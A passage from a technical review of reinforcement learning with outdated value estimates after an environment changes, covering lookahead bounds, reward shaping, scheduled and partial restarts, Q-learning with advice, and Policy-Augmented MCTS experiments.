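For an agent that carries out each plan to the end, this bound follows from Singh and Yee's argument about greedy choices. The error in each score is now γᴴε, and the discount from one choice to the next is γᴴ because the agent chooses only once every H steps. When H = 1, the bound is the same as Singh and Yee's.

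Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to a model that is itself wrong. (They work with costs and a stale Q-function, but the structure is the same.) Let α be the largest total error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured in the same way as η. Yin and colleagues summarise the result as

loss ≤ O( αHγ/(1−γ) + εγᴴ/(1−γᴴ) )

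where O( ) leaves out constants. Errors in the model accumulate over a longer plan, while errors in the old values fade. There is a best H in between, but Bhardwaj and colleagues note that α and ε are usually unknown, so the agent can't calculate it.

The factor 1/(1−γᴴ) makes the bound on the loss too small for an agent that replans after every step, as both papers describe their agents doing, and the denominator has to be 1−γ instead. Suppose an agent looks two steps ahead with γ = 0.9. It can leave along a path for a true value of 20, or wait where it is for a reward of 0.39 per step. Let the stale value be 1 too high in the first cell of the path, 1 too low in the second and correct elsewhere. Leaving at once then scores 19.19, and waiting one step before leaving scores 19.20. The agent therefore waits, and because it faces the same choice each time it replans, it never leaves. It earns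 3.9 in total and loses 16.1, whereas the formula with 1−γᴴ gives a maximum loss of 8.5.

If the old values are improvable, Yin and colleagues prove a much better bound:

loss ≤ O( αHγ/(1−γ) + γᴴε )

With an exact model, the agent's return is at most γᴴε below the optimum. Planning one step further never lowers the best score, because the agent can always add an action that preserves the stale value. When it replans after each move, it can therefore finish its previous plan, add one such action, and match the score it started with, so it earns at least that score. That score is at most γᴴε below the true optimum, because one of the plans the agent considers is to follow the optimal policy for H steps.

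The same argument gives the correct general bound for replanning. If the end of an episode counts as a state like any other, subtracting a large enough constant from all the stale values makes them improvable without changing any choice. A constant of ε(1+γ)/(1−γ) is always enough. Subtracting it raises the value error to at most 2ε/(1−γ), so the loss is at most 2γᴴε/(1−γ). The table compares the three bounds for ε = 1, γ = 0.99 and an exact model.

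| Steps of lookahead H | Any old values, each plan carried out in full | Any old values, replanning every step | Improvable old values, replanning every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 198 | 198 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 18.9 | 181 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 73.2 | 0.37 |

Improvability matters most when H is small. Yin and colleagues state their theorem for this case, requiring H to be "sufficiently small" without specifying how small. Their proof doesn't use this requirement when the model is exact. With a learned model, a small H keeps the first term small. The constants omitted from that term include the range of the stale values, which can be as large as R/(1−γ). The theorem also assumes that ε and α hold for every state and action and that the condition holds in every state. An agent can check the condition only where it knows the new dynamics.

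### Using old values to shape rewards

An agent without a model can't look ahead, but it can still use the old V by adding a bonus to each reward it receives. In potential-based reward shaping, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Here Φ would be the old V. In the corridor, a step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 and a step from cell 3 to cell 2 earns 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.54. As Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, when Φ is the optimal V every optimal action earns exactly zero and every other action less. This is still true after the rewiring, because the bonus depends on where the agent goes and not on what it presses. If all its Q-values start at zero, one wrong press in a cell is enough to make the other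 button look better.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that a Q-learning agent with this bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if their selection rule depends only on differences between Q-values, as greedy selection does. Shaping with the old V is therefore equivalent to starting every action in a state at the same value, V_old(s). The agent keeps its knowledge of which cells are good but forgets which button leads to them, so after the rewiring this is a better starting point than the old Q-table.

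Shaping leaves the optimal policy alone because the bonuses cancel. Over T steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the order of the policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and adds that the optimal Q-values fall by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The theorem holds for any potential, even an outdated one.

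If the agent sums rewards over only H steps, the term γᴴΦ(s_H) remains, which depends on the state the agent has reached by then. Since −Φ(s₀) is the same for all plans, maximising the shaped reward over H steps is the same as H-step lookahead with Φ as the final value. At the closed door, each step of waiting earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 8.1 − 8.1 = −0.81. Over four steps, waiting totals −2.79 after discounting, while setting off towards the side passage totals −3.32, so waiting is better. Over an unlimited horizon, waiting totals −8.1 and the side passage still totals −3.32, so the agent should leave. Yin and colleagues choose the short horizon deliberately because its bias favours behaviour that worked in the simulator.

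When this bias is unwelcome, the standard remedy is to set the potential of the last state to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) objects that all failed attempts then have the same return, so the agent can't tell from the return how close it came to the goal. For a planner that stops after four steps, the remedy would remove the old values entirely. The bias is minor when the time limit is long. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate that with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

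Preserving the optimal policy doesn't guarantee that the agent finds it sooner. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials on a small grid where a line of lava with a single opening separates the agent from the goal. One potential used the length of the shortest path. The other used the straight-line distance, which doesn't account for the lava, much as a V learned before the door closed doesn't account for the closed door. The shortest-path potential sped up learning. The straight-line potential did no better than no shaping, and the agent died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. Learning speed also depends on the initial Q-values. In a 25 × 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the optimal V as the potential, and the agent learned quickly when these values were all zero but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they were all 1 or all −1.

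Cheng and colleagues argue that shaping may also disappoint because the agent still has to work out long-term consequences itself over the full horizon. Their method shortens the horizon by lowering the discount factor from γ to λγ, and uses old values to account for what happens beyond it. In simulated robot tasks, the same algorithm learned faster with this method than without guidance, but did worse with ordinary shaping.

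### Values that are right up to a constant factor

The results so far require either a small error ε or a condition in every state. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, ask what an agent can do with values that may be far off, but only by a limited factor:

V_old(s) ≤ V_new(s) ≤ β V_old(s)

The factor β is at least 1 and the same for all states. With β = 1.5, a state with a stale value of 4 is worth between 4 and 6. If the agent can reach another state with a stale value of 8 just as easily, it doesn't need to explore the first one. With β = 3, the first state could be worth 12, so the agent has to explore it.

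Their algorithm builds on UCBVI, a standard method that adds an exploration bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried. The new algorithm makes this bonus proportional to the stale values of the states an action leads to, so the agent explores less where values can't be high. It also caps every estimated value at βV_old(s). These caps play the same role as the ceilings in LRMax, but they are set by multiplying the old value rather than adding to it.

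The total reward lost while learning then has two parts. One grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The other grows with its square root, as in ordinary UCBVI, but includes only the loss from states that the old values could not rule out. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, old values that are good enough can eliminate the half without the goal. The theorem covers problems with a table of states, episodes of fixed length and known rewards between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues also show how the agent can find a suitable β as it learns, without knowing it in advance.

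The guarantee depends on βV_old being an upper limit on the true value. As with LRMax's ceilings, a limit that is too high only causes extra exploration, but one below the true value can keep the agent from finding the best route. Increasing β fixes this except where the old value is zero. For example, if a room had no route to any reward and someone then opens a door from it to the goal, βV_old is still zero there for every β, so the agent has no reason to go in.

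## What theory says about relearning from old values or from nothing

Given unlimited time, Q-learning's starting values make no difference. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, prove this even for an environment that never stops changing, provided that it eventually stays close to some fixed base environment. Under Q-learning's usual conditions on exploration and step sizes, the Q-values end up within 4d/(1−γ) of the base environment's correct values, whether they start as old values or as zeros. Here d is the largest long-run distance between the correct values of the changing environment and those of the base. After a single abrupt change, the new environment is the base and d = 0, so the agent converges to the correct values from either start.

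While the environment keeps changing, the neighbourhood can be too wide to be useful. Suppose the bridge's success rate p varies between 0.9 and 1, around a base of 0.95. The correct Q(Bridge) then stays within d = 0.052 of its base value of 8.95, but the theorem only guarantees estimates within 4 × 0.052 / 0.1 = 2.1, which is more than Bridge's 0.85 lead over Road. An agent that doesn't know d has to use an upper bound on it, which makes the limit much looser. *Distributed Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this for a routing problem and gets an upper bound of 641.4 on d and a limit of 12,828.

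The theorem also leaves open how long convergence takes. With a step size of 1/n at the n-th visit, an estimate is roughly the average of everything the agent has seen there. If the agent made 1,000 visits before the change, it needs another 1,000 afterward to halve the error. An agent that starts from nothing has no old experience to average out, but it has to learn everything again. The two agents differ in how much reward they lose while relearning.

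Csáji and Monostori compared relearning from old values with relearning from nothing in a simulated factory, where a Q-learning scheduler assigned a few dozen jobs to 20 resources. At step 100, a resource broke down or became available, or a job arrived or dropped out. They report that continuing from the obsolete values was much more efficient than starting again, though they plot the restarted scheduler only for the breakdown. In a second test, on 10 × 10 grids with mines, they made moves go astray at random. The average cost per episode rose from −55.5 (a net gain) to 46.0 as this randomness grew to its maximum. When they instead varied the costs, by up to the full cost of hitting a mine, the average rose only to −6.8. But unreliable moves make the task harder for any agent, so these averages don't show how much of the increase came from outdated values.

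### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Dynamic regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with the best policy for each moment's environment. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, define it for a task that the agent repeats in episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting:

dynamic regret = Σ [ V*ₘ(s₁) − Vₘ(s₁) ]

The sum runs over episodes m. V*ₘ(s₁) is the best achievable value from the starting state in that episode's environment, and Vₘ(s₁) is the value of the policy the agent used. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the single best policy over all episodes, so it doesn't count the loss from failing to switch policies when the environment changes. If an agent loses 1.67 per episode on the decayed bridge and takes 50 episodes to switch to the road, its dynamic regret grows by 83.5.

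The amount of unavoidable regret depends on how much the environment changes, which Mao and colleagues measure with a variation budget Δ. They add the largest change in any expected reward to the transition change η between consecutive episodes, then sum the results over all episodes. Their model allows different dynamics at each of the H steps, so a lasting change counts once per step. When the bridge decays to p = 0.2, η is 1.6, so with H = 10 this one event adds 16 to Δ.

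### Forgetting on a schedule

The algorithm of Mao and colleagues, RestartQ-UCB, deliberately discards everything it has learned at regular intervals. It works as follows:

- It divides the episodes into D epochs. At the start of each, it sets every Q-value to the most that the agent could possibly still earn, which is H at the first step, H−1 at the second, and so on.
- In every state it takes the action with the highest Q-value.
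- It updates an entry after a batch of visits, using only that batch. The new estimate is the average result plus an exploration bonus that shrinks as the batches get longer.
- It adopts the new estimate only if this is lower than the current one.

The agent therefore begins each epoch with all its value estimates far too high, and learning can only lower them. As with the upper bounds in Lecarpentier and colleagues' LRMax, an estimate that is too high only causes extra exploration, but one below the true value may never be corrected. Suppose two actions are worth 6 and 5, and the agent estimates them at 4 and 5. It takes the second action every time and gets the 5 it expects, so it loses 1 per episode and never learns that the first action is better. Old values are therefore a safe starting point for this kind of learner if the environment has got worse, but not if it has improved.

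The environment can also improve during an epoch and leave some estimates too low. Mao and colleagues first add an allowance for this to every estimate, then prove that the agent does not need it. Without it, the estimates may be lower than the true values, but by at most an amount proportional to the change within the epoch, and the regret bound stays the same.

The best number of restarts balances two losses. In an epoch of T/D steps, where T is the total number of steps, learning S states and A actions from nothing costs on the order of H√(SAT/D), so all D epochs together cost H√(SATD). Acting on estimates that lag behind the environment costs about HΔT/D, because the changes in an epoch can affect all its episodes. More restarts increase the first loss and reduce the second. The two are equal when D = (Δ²T/SA)^(1/3), and the total is then on the order of

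H (SAΔ)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

ignoring constants and logarithms. For a fixed Δ, the average loss per step halves when the agent runs eight times as long. If Δ grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, and the average loss need not fall at all.

Mao and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least (SAΔ)^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3) on some problem. Restarting from nothing is therefore within a factor of H^(1/3) of the best possible guarantee. The proof uses an environment whose dynamics switch abruptly from one hard problem to another, where nothing learned in one helps with the next. The lower bound doesn't apply to smaller changes, such as one road closing in a city, so it isn't a general argument against keeping old values.

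Choosing D requires knowing Δ in advance. When Δ is unknown, a second version of the algorithm tries different restart rates in successive phases and favours those that have produced the most reward. This adds a term of H^(3/4) T^(3/4) to the regret.

Mao and colleagues tested RestartQ-UCB on a "combination lock", a standard problem designed to be hard to explore. When the environment changed abruptly, it earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts. It earned 2.52 times as much as an algorithm that also restarted but explored by taking occasional random actions, so on this problem the method of exploration mattered more than restarting.

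Q-learning without optimism has much weaker guarantees, even when the environment is fixed. In *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) prove the first regret bound for the classical algorithm in the discounted setting. If the agent chooses actions randomly but increasingly favors those with high Q-values, regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of steps N when action gaps are small. Mixing in some uniformly random actions gives a bound of about N^(9/10) regardless of the gaps. Running ten times as long then lowers the bound on average regret per step by only 21%.

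### Restarting only as far as necessary

An agent that knows how far values can have moved doesn't need to raise them all the way to the maximum. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call this a partial restart. They prove that between any two episodes no optimal Q-value changes by more than

Δ_r + ½ Δ_p × (largest optimal value at any later step)

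where Δ_r and Δ_p are the parts of the variation budget for rewards and for transition probabilities. The agent adds this amount to each learned value. The factor ½ is there because any probability that moves towards better states has to come from somewhere else, so at most half of the total change can raise a value.

For example, let H = 10, and suppose that only the dynamics change, with Δ_p = 0.5 and a largest later value of 4. The permitted change is ½ × 0.5 × 4 = 1. A first-step action with a learned value of 2 then restarts at 3, instead of at 10 as in a full restart. Suppose the other action in that state has a learned value of 3.5. It restarts at 4.5, so the agent tries it first. If it is still worth 3.5, its estimate settles near 3.5, which is above 3, and the agent never has to try the first action again. After a full restart, the agent would have to try the first action often enough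 to bring that action's estimate down from 10 to below 3.5.

This fails if the budget is too low. If the first action has improved from 2 to 4, its new starting value of 3 is too low, so the agent stays with the second action and loses 0.5 every time. The method also assumes that learned values have not fallen below the lowest correct value of the past epoch. If they have, adding the permitted change may not raise them enough. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that the budget is usually unknown in practice and suggest entering a value that is certainly too high, which makes the restart more like a full one. The method has no advantage when the change is large, as with the decayed bridge, where the 16 units permit a change of eight times the largest value.

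Unlike LRMax, a partial restart uses one allowance for the whole table. That allowance is looser when the change is local, but the agent doesn't have to learn a model.

Nonaka and colleagues also change the timing. Their adaptive restarts replace the fixed schedule with a forecast. The agent first measures how many episodes it needs to learn the task, and uses that number as the length of a window. It records the reward from the first window, r_L, when it was still learning, the reward from the best window so far, r_B, and the reward from the latest one, r_C. With n windows left before the end, it restarts if

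r_C × n < r_L + r_B × (n − 1)

The left side is the reward the agent expects if it carries on, and the right side is the reward it expects from one window of relearning followed by a return to its best level. Suppose the agent earns r_L = 20 per window while relearning, r_B = 100 at its best level and r_C = 90 now. With ten windows left, carrying on would bring 900 and restarting 920, so the agent restarts. With five left, carrying on would bring 450 and restarting 420, so it keeps its old values even though they earn a tenth less than its best level. The forecast assumes that the old best level is still attainable. If the change has made the task harder for every policy, the agent may restart and gain nothing.

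The third method, the selective restart, adjusts only some of the entries. When the agent revisits a state and action, it compares the new estimate with the one from the previous visit. It then raises or lowers the Q-values along the path that led there, depending on how the difference compares with the permitted change. Nonaka and colleagues describe the size of these adjustments as a heuristic that still needs a theoretical basis.

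The methods were tested in two simulated environments. The first was a random problem with five states and five actions, which gradually changed into one new random problem after another. The second was the combination lock, which changed abruptly every 1,001 episodes in one version and gradually in the other. Each test had five runs.

| Method | Environment | Dynamic regret compared with RestartQ-UCB |
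| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial and adaptive restarts | Random problem | 74% lower |
| Partial and adaptive restarts | Combination lock, abrupt changes | 45% lower |
| Selective restarts | Combination lock, abrupt changes | 91% lower |

Much of the gain on the random problem came from not restarting. RestartQ-UCB kept discarding policies that still earned the maximum reward, while the adaptive version rarely restarted. The 91% is harder to interpret because the selective restarts were used with a different learning algorithm, RandomizedQ, which updates its values after every step. The comparison doesn't include RandomizedQ alone, so it's unclear how much the restarts contributed. This combination also began to lose ground after several thousand episodes. The settings that worked best for RestartQ-UCB removed its exploration bonus, so only the high starting values made the agent explore, and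 the theoretical guarantee no longer applied.

### Old values as advice

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, ask more generally when starting with a table of predicted Q-values reduces an agent's regret in an unknown but fixed environment. The predictions may come from an earlier task and may be wrong.

Their main condition is that, at each step of the episode, the predicted value of the best action in each state must be at least its true value. The predictions for all other actions can be wrong in any way without violating the condition. They call predictions that meet it a distillation of the optimal Q-values.

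If the condition holds, regret depends on the size of a set called the fooling set. It contains every action whose predicted value exceeds the true optimal value of its state, and every suboptimal action whose predicted value equals it. A comparable algorithm without advice has a regret bound on the order of √(H⁵SAT). With advice, the bound becomes √(H⁵T|F|), where |F| is the size of the fooling set. If the set contains a hundredth of all state-action pairs, the bound is a tenth of what it is without advice.

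Other errors don't matter because the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted value. The best action's predicted value is at least the state's true value, so the agent has no reason to try an action predicted below that level, however inaccurate the prediction. An inferior action predicted above that level may look best, and the agent must then try it until the data show otherwise.

A single underestimate can make the advice worthless. In an example from Golowich and Moitra, one state has A actions. The best is worth 1 and the others are each worth 1−g, where g is small. The predictions are 1−g for every action, so they are wrong only about the best one and don't reveal which one it is. The agent has to search as if it had no advice, and its regret is on the order of A/g. If the one wrong prediction is for an inferior action instead, regret falls to about 1/g.

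The bridge example shows both cases. An agent that learned its values at p = 1 and now faces p = 0.2 values Bridge at 9 and Road at 8.1. Road is now the best action and its value is correct, so the condition holds in S, and the fooling set contains only Bridge. An agent that learned its values at p = 0.2 values Bridge at 7.63 and Road at 8.1. If someone repairs the bridge, Bridge becomes the best action with a correct value of 9, and the condition fails. In both cases, Bridge is the one action in S with the wrong learned value.

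An agent that knows a limit ε on how far values have moved can restore the condition by adding ε to every old value, as in a partial restart. The fooling set then includes only actions whose old value was within 2ε of the old best, which is the same cut-off used to rule out actions by their old values. The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of actions within this cut-off.

When there is no such limit, the agent needs protection against bad predictions. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm keeps upper and lower confidence limits on each value and corrects predictions that conflict with them. It starts with ordinary optimistic exploration, for a length of time that depends on a parameter λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means more trust in the predictions. At λ = 0.01, the bound for arbitrary predictions is ten times higher than at λ = 1, while the part of the bound for good predictions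 that doesn't depend on the fooling set is ten times lower. If the predictions for the best action are too low by up to ε, the bound gains a term proportional to εT, so a small loss may continue for as long as the agent runs.

### The cost of repairing values by computation

An agent that knows exactly what changed doesn't need to explore, but it still has to calculate the new values. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, show that in the worst case even a small change requires a large calculation. In their setting, each update moves probability from one next state to another for a single state-action pair, and the algorithm must then supply the new optimal value of the starting state. They prove that, averaged over a long series of updates, the time per update has to be almost proportional to SAH, the number of states times actions times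 steps, which is close to the time needed to start over.

The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. Under this conjecture, as the formula's clauses get longer, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. The conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP.

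In rough outline, the agent in the difficult environment chooses one of many actions, and each action leads at random to one of its own set of intermediate states. Some intermediate states lead to a reward and the rest to nothing. The best action is the one whose set overlaps most with the rewarding states. A few updates change which intermediate states are rewarding, and any other action may then be the best. Finding it takes an algorithm almost as much work as comparing all the actions.

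This applies to very rough values as well as exact ones. Repeating the construction in layers makes the difference so large that an algorithm needs the same time even if it only has to distinguish an optimal value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100. The same limit holds for maintaining a nearly optimal policy. Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be preferable to updating.

The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every sequence of local changes. Approximate reuse can still work, because the theorem concerns the worst case and its updates are as large as possible. Each update that redirects an intermediate state moves all of that state's probability from reward to no reward or back, so η = 2. If probabilities shift only slightly, the perturbation bound guarantees that the old values are still approximately right, and the agent can keep them without calculating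 anything. Even a complete closure may affect few routes, in which case most old values stay correct. How much the theorem matters in practice also depends on the size of the problem, since a full recalculation may be quite manageable for a million state-action pairs.

Updating values takes much less computation when an action is added than when one is changed. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that keeps the value within ε of optimal in an average time of about H⁵/ε³ per new action, regardless of the number of states. A new action can only raise values. The algorithm passes an increase on to other states only when it exceeds ε/(4H), and since no value can exceed H, this happens at most 4H²/ε times per state. When existing actions change, values can go up and down repeatedly, so this argument doesn't apply.

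### Improvements that go unnoticed

So a new shortcut is comparatively easy to take into account once the agent has been told about it, but harder than other changes for an agent to discover by itself.

The agent that learned its values while p was 0.2 takes the road. Suppose engineers then repair the bridge. The road still leads to the same place and gives the expected rewards, so the agent's updates don't change its values. It loses 0.9 on every trip by not using the bridge, but nothing in its experience indicates this. By contrast, an agent that uses a bridge as it decays finds out quickly, because it fails to cross.

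More generally, a change that affects only actions the agent never takes leaves the agent's return the same. If those actions have become worse, the change adds no regret, because the best possible return can't have risen. If they have become better, the agent may be missing a higher return, but it can't tell from its observations, which are the same as before.

Richard Sutton demonstrated this with two mazes, which Sutton and Barto describe in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The agent, Dyna-Q, learns a model of the maze from experience and uses simulated steps from this model to update its Q-values. In the blocking maze, the short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. The agent ran into the new wall, corrected its model and eventually found the other path. In the shortcut maze, a shorter path opened after 3,000 steps while the old one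 stayed open. Dyna-Q never found the shorter path because its model still had a wall there, so further planning only confirmed the old route.

Occasional random actions help little if the shortcut is far from the usual path. With four actions and a random choice 10% of the time, any particular exploratory move has a probability of 2.5%, so the chance of making five specific ones in a row is about one in 100 million. The repaired bridge is easier to reach because it takes only one exploratory action. With a step size of 0.1, four successful crossings raise Q(Bridge) from 7.63 to just above 8.1. An agent that tries the bridge on 5% of its trips would need about 80 trips to make four crossings.

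Sutton's solution was a variant called Dyna-Q+, which adds an exploration bonus of κ√τ to the simulated reward for an action, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried it and κ is a small constant. This agent did find the shortcut. With κ = 0.01, the bonus makes up the difference of 0.47 between Road and Bridge after about 2,200 steps. If the difference were twice as large, this would take four times as long. The agent thus retests promising alternatives more often than poor ones, but it keeps losing reward on these tests even when nothing has changed.

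Scheduled restarts find improvements for a similar reason. They raise every value to the maximum, including those of actions the agent had given up on. Adaptive restarts respond only to a fall in reward, so they miss any change that doesn't cause one, as Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge. *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with the same limitation. The agent keeps its Q-values after a change and increases the exploration bonus whenever a transition looks unlikely given its recent experience. In grid worlds and on Frozen Lake, it had lower regret than the same algorithm with an ordinary bonus. But the larger bonus goes to the action the agent has just taken, so an improved action that it no longer takes doesn't get it.

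Deterioration can also stay hidden until the task changes. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, give the example of a robot with a weakened joint that its present task doesn't use. They call a change dormant if the current policy produces exactly the same distribution of observations before and after it. Watching the robot for longer then provides no information about the fault, and only a deliberate test of the joint can reveal it. Their method has a limited budget for such tests and must use it before the next task is known. It chooses the test with the largest expected reduction in risk for possible future tasks, relative to how much of the budget the test uses. For each task, it then calculates a cautious lower estimate of the return from a corrected policy. If the estimate is below a required minimum, the robot uses a safe fallback policy instead.

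## Experiments that plan with old values and a current model

An agent that knows the new dynamics may have only seconds to work out what they imply. A common method for this is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many possible futures from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. Each simulation has four steps:

- The agent moves down the tree of futures it has already tried. At each node it takes the action with the highest Ḡ + c√(ln N / n). Here Ḡ is the action's average return so far, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action there, and the constant c sets how much it explores.
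- When it reaches a node with an untried action, it adds that action to the tree.
- From there it continues, usually with random actions, to the end of the task or a fixed horizon.
- It includes the resulting return in the average of every action along the path.

The search finds the best action if it runs enough simulations, but large problems need a great many. For example, Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and Dubey (2022) calculate in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search* that there are 7.3 × 10²⁵ ways to assign 20 ambulances to 30 waiting places.

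### Averaging old values with search results

Policy-Augmented MCTS (PA-MCTS) uses stale Q-values to make up for a short search. The 2022 version mixes them into the average returns at every node of the tree. In the later version, Pettet and colleagues leave the search as it is and mix only at the end, choosing the action with the highest

α Q_old(s, a) + (1−α) Ḡ(s, a)

The weight α ranges from 0, where the agent relies on the search alone, to 1, where it acts greedily on its stale values. Mixing outside the tree reportedly works at least as well as mixing inside it and is easier to analyse.

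Mixing can help because stale values have a constant error, while the error in search estimates varies from one search to the next. In the bridge example at p = 0.5, Bridge is truly worth 8.18 and Road 8.1, so an agent using search alone may choose wrongly if its estimate of the difference is off by more than 0.08. The stale values put Bridge ahead by 0.9. At α = 0.5, Bridge's lead in the mixture is 0.49 before search error, and that error is halved. The agent then chooses correctly unless the search estimate of the difference is off by more than 0.98.

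At p = 0.2 the same mixture is harmful. A perfect search finds 7.63 for Bridge and 8.1 for Road, but averaging with the stale value of 9 raises Bridge to 8.32, so the agent chooses Bridge. It would choose Road only if α were below 0.34. More simulations can't correct this, because α doesn't change as the search improves. The 2022 paper proposes an α that shrinks as the search proceeds, but all its experiments set the rate of decay to zero.

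### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose that the stale values are wrong by at most ε and the search estimates by at most δ. The mixed score of any action is then within αε + (1−α)δ of its true value. Two actions keep their correct order if their true values differ by more than twice that amount. This gives the condition that Pettet and colleagues prove for choosing the best action:

αε + (1−α)δ ≤ ψ_new / 2

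where ψ_new is the action gap in the new environment. They also bound the loss from using the mixture at every step:

loss ≤ 2(αε + (1−α)δ) / (1−γ)

This is Singh and Yee's bound for greedy choices, with the weighted error in place of ε.

Both results are correct, but the agent doesn't know ψ_new. Corollary 2.2 of the paper therefore replaces it with a quantity the agent can calculate from the old gap ψ, and states that the choice is optimal if

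αε + (1−α)δ ≤ ψ/2 + ε

As with the action-gap condition, this wrongly uses the largest possible new gap, ψ + 2ε, but a guarantee requires the smallest. At α = 1 the corollary reduces to 0 ≤ ψ/2, which always holds. When δ is no larger than ε, it also holds for every other α, so the range of safe weights the paper derives from it excludes nothing. The extended abstract by Pettet and colleagues, published at a 2024 conference, keeps the loss bound but omits the corollary.

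The smallest possible new gap is ψ − 2ε, and using it gives a sound condition:

αε + (1−α)δ ≤ ψ/2 − ε

For example, if the bridge decays only to p = 0.9, then ε = 0.099 and the right side is 0.45 − 0.099 = 0.351. With a search error of up to 0.5, the agent is guaranteed to choose correctly if α is at least 0.37. At p = 0.2 the right side is negative, so no α guarantees the correct choice.

The sound condition has limited use because it can hold only if ψ is at least 2ε, and the action-gap condition then already ensures that the stale greedy action is still best. The agent can use the sound condition to work out how much of a noisy search it can mix in without spoiling a choice that was already right, but the condition never holds when the search has to correct the stale values.

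The loss bound gives no reason to mix the two estimates either. The weighted error αε + (1−α)δ is linear in α, so it is smallest when the agent uses only the more accurate estimate. The argument for mixing depends on typical errors instead of the largest possible ones. Suppose the stale error is a constant b and the search errors average zero with standard deviation σ. The mean squared error of the mixture is then α²b² + (1−α)²σ², which is lowest at α = σ²/(b² + σ²). If b and σ are both 1, the best α is 0.5, and the root mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.71. In real searches, the errors tend not to average zero, because the averages from a short search include a lot of random play and tend to be too low.

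Pettet and colleagues also offer tests for when the mixture and one of its components choose different actions. The mixture's action is at least as good as the one search alone would choose if its stale value is higher by at least 2ε. It is at least as good as the one the stale values alone would choose if its search estimate is higher by at least 2δ. The published conditions are slightly stricter. Applying these tests again requires knowing ε or δ.

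### Choosing the weight by simulation

In practice, the agent chooses α by running PA-MCTS in a simulator of the new environment with several values of α and only a few search iterations, then keeping the α that earns the most reward. In Cart Pole, a standard test in which the agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top, this took 80 seconds with the trials running in parallel. Pettet and colleagues found that 25 iterations identified nearly the same α as 100. The best α was usually above 0.5 when the environment had changed little, and lowest when the change was large and the agent had time for a longer search.

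This procedure gives one weight, α, for all states. After a local change, such as the decay of a single bridge, the agent should ignore its old values near the bridge and could trust them elsewhere, but one weight doesn't allow both.

The candidate weights in the trials include 0 and 1, so PA-MCTS can always use the stale values alone or the search alone. If the trials lead to a good choice of weight, it can hardly do worse than the better of the two, so a tie with either one is not evidence that mixing helps.

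### Results in four environments

Pettet and colleagues took the stale values from a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a neural network that learns Q-values, trained in the original version of each environment. Cart Pole gives one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 2,500. The Frozen Lake score is the share of runs that reach the goal. In Cliff Walking, the agent scores more for a shorter route and nothing if it falls. In Lunar Lander, it has to land a spacecraft on a pad. Pettet and colleagues compared PA-MCTS against the stale network, search alone, and AlphaZero, which uses a trained neural network inside the search.

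| Environment and change | Stale values only | Search only | AlphaZero | PA-MCTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole, gravity 20 m/s² | 2,500 | 918 | 2,279 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, gravity 50 m/s² | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, gravity 500 m/s² | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| Cart Pole, pole of 1.0 kg | 500 | 893 | 1,340 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, pole of 1.2 kg | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
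| Cart Pole, pole of 1.3 kg | 475 | 904 | 1,346 | 904 |
| Frozen Lake, intended move 63% of the time | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Frozen Lake, intended move 33% of the time | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Cliff Walking, 10% chance of slipping | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
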